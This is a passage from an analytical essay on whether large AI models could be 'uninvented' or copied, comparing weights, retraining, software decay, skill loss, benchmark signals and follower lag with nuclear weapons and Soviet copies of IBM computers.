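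Copying the weights avoids all these differences. The copy is the same model, although rounding may still make its answers differ slightly on different hardware. Retraining produces a similar model, which is good enough for most purposes but not for someone who wants to rely on safety tests that the developer ran on the original.

### What fades when practice stops

The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented depends on skills dying out with the people who have them. Nobody has tested whether this would happen with large AI models, because no leading developer has stopped training them for long and then tried to start again. Engineers who left the work would presumably get worse at it, as other skilled people do. But training methods change quickly, so much of their knowledge would be out of date before they forgot it.

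Large models would be harder to uninvent completely than nuclear weapons, because people who had forgotten how to train a model could still run an old one as long as they had its weights, suitable code and working hardware.

The code needs upkeep, however, because it relies on libraries that other people maintain and can stop working when those libraries change. OpenAI wrote its GPT-2 code for the first version of Google's TensorFlow library, and the code loads a component from a module called `contrib`. Google removed that module from TensorFlow 2, released in September 2019, so the program stops at its opening lines when run with the newer library. A user can install the old library, but that requires an old version of Python.

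An engineer can save a copy of the whole software environment, but the copy works only while someone has hardware that can run it. IBM kept its new machines compatible with its old ones, which spared its customers much of this trouble and let Soviet programmers move their old ES programs to newer IBM computers. Nobody has promised to keep machine-learning software compatible for that long.

People can also stop practising while production continues, if AI does more of the work. Chuma and colleagues cite two studies that suggest this. Budzyń and colleagues found that after experienced doctors had routinely used AI during colonoscopies for a few months, they found fewer growths when working without it. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who learned a new library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned without it. Neither study was about training large models, but AI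 developers increasingly use AI in their work. Terence Tao has noticed a similar problem in mathematics, where people who get a result by prompting an AI often cannot answer questions about it.

A developer in this position might not notice its engineers losing skill until a problem came up that the AI could not solve. This loss would matter less if AI became able to solve such problems itself.

### Knowing that it can be done

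Hiroshima told other countries that an atomic bomb was possible, and the Moscow group's results gave the Glasgow physicists a reason to keep trying. The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a team thinks there is an even chance that a method can work at all, and that if it can, each attempt has a 10% chance of success. After ten failures, the team should put the chance that the method can work at

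0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ / (0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5) ≈ 26%

After 20 failures, the figure falls to 11%, and the team might reasonably give up. A team that knows somebody else has succeeded can attribute its failures to its own execution and keep trying.

AI developers usually tell copiers more than this. A published score shows how well a method can work, so copiers can see how far their own results fall short. DAPO's researchers, for example, knew their first result was too low because DeepSeek had scored much higher with the same starting model. A public model also lets anyone check that the ability is real and find where it fails.

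A misleading score can keep copiers working towards something that does not exist. Meta used specially tuned versions of Llama 4 to improve its results, so this risk is real. When people can use the model themselves, they are likely to discover the problem much sooner than the Glasgow group could have if the Moscow figures had been wrong.

### Who decides when to trust the code

Weapons designers needed judgment because their computer codes matched old tests but might be wrong about a new design. AI developers face a similar problem when they use small trial models to predict how a large one will behave. But AI developers can train the large model and test it, while American weapons designers have not been able to explode a weapon since 1992.

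The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of who makes these judgments. AI wrote 25% of new code at Google in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and later 75%, with human developers reviewing it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Better evidence comes from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), which found that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by then, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole.

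The 88% figure shows that people remained involved, but not that they supplied judgment the AI lacked. Typing a short request may count the same as noticing a fatal mistake. The other 12% of changes could have been the easiest. A better measure would be how often people overruled the AI on an important decision and were right.

This may already be changing. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The article describes this as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. People could still be making the main decisions, but his claim is hard to reconcile with the October finding unless the two used different measures or the effect grew quickly. Kavukcuoglu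 also had an interest in making the company's progress look impressive.

Models may be worse at judging their own reliability than at writing code. Collins and Thorne say that people assess their own expertise before claiming to know something, whereas language models do not. *More problems of large language models* (2026) sorts the models' failures into 13 kinds, three of which involve this lack of self-assessment. It gives an example of each kind but does not measure how common each one is, so it cannot show whether newer models are improving.

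AI systems could learn much of the tacit judgment needed to train large models through practice, because training runs leave records of what engineers tried and what happened next. Nuclear weapons designers' judgment was harder to pass on, partly because each test explosion destroyed most of the evidence. The main limit for AI is that there are few very large runs to learn from, so judgment about those runs is likely to take AI the longest to acquire.

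### Following without falling further behind

Like the Soviet engineers who copied IBM's computers, someone copying an AI model has to wait for the original, but can then finish much faster. Copying the weights takes only as long as transferring the file and getting it running.

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the leaders are moving. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, as it did on average from 2012 to 2023, a copier whose methods are L months out of date would need 2^(L/8) times as much computing power as the leader to match its performance. A two-year lag like OPT-175B's would require eight times as much, but a two-month lag like DAPO's only about 1.2 times. A rich follower could make up the smaller difference by renting more processors. The Soviet designers could not add processors in this way because their factories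 could not make enough good chips.

AI developers are also less committed to the models they copy than the ES designers were to IBM's architecture. A company that has copied one language model can base its next on a different design if its own researchers find a better one.

To improve on what it copies, a company would need to know which experiments to try. A company that only copies gets little practice at choosing experiments, and it sees the leaders' successes but few of their failures. It would also fall further behind if the leaders published less or kept their best models to themselves.
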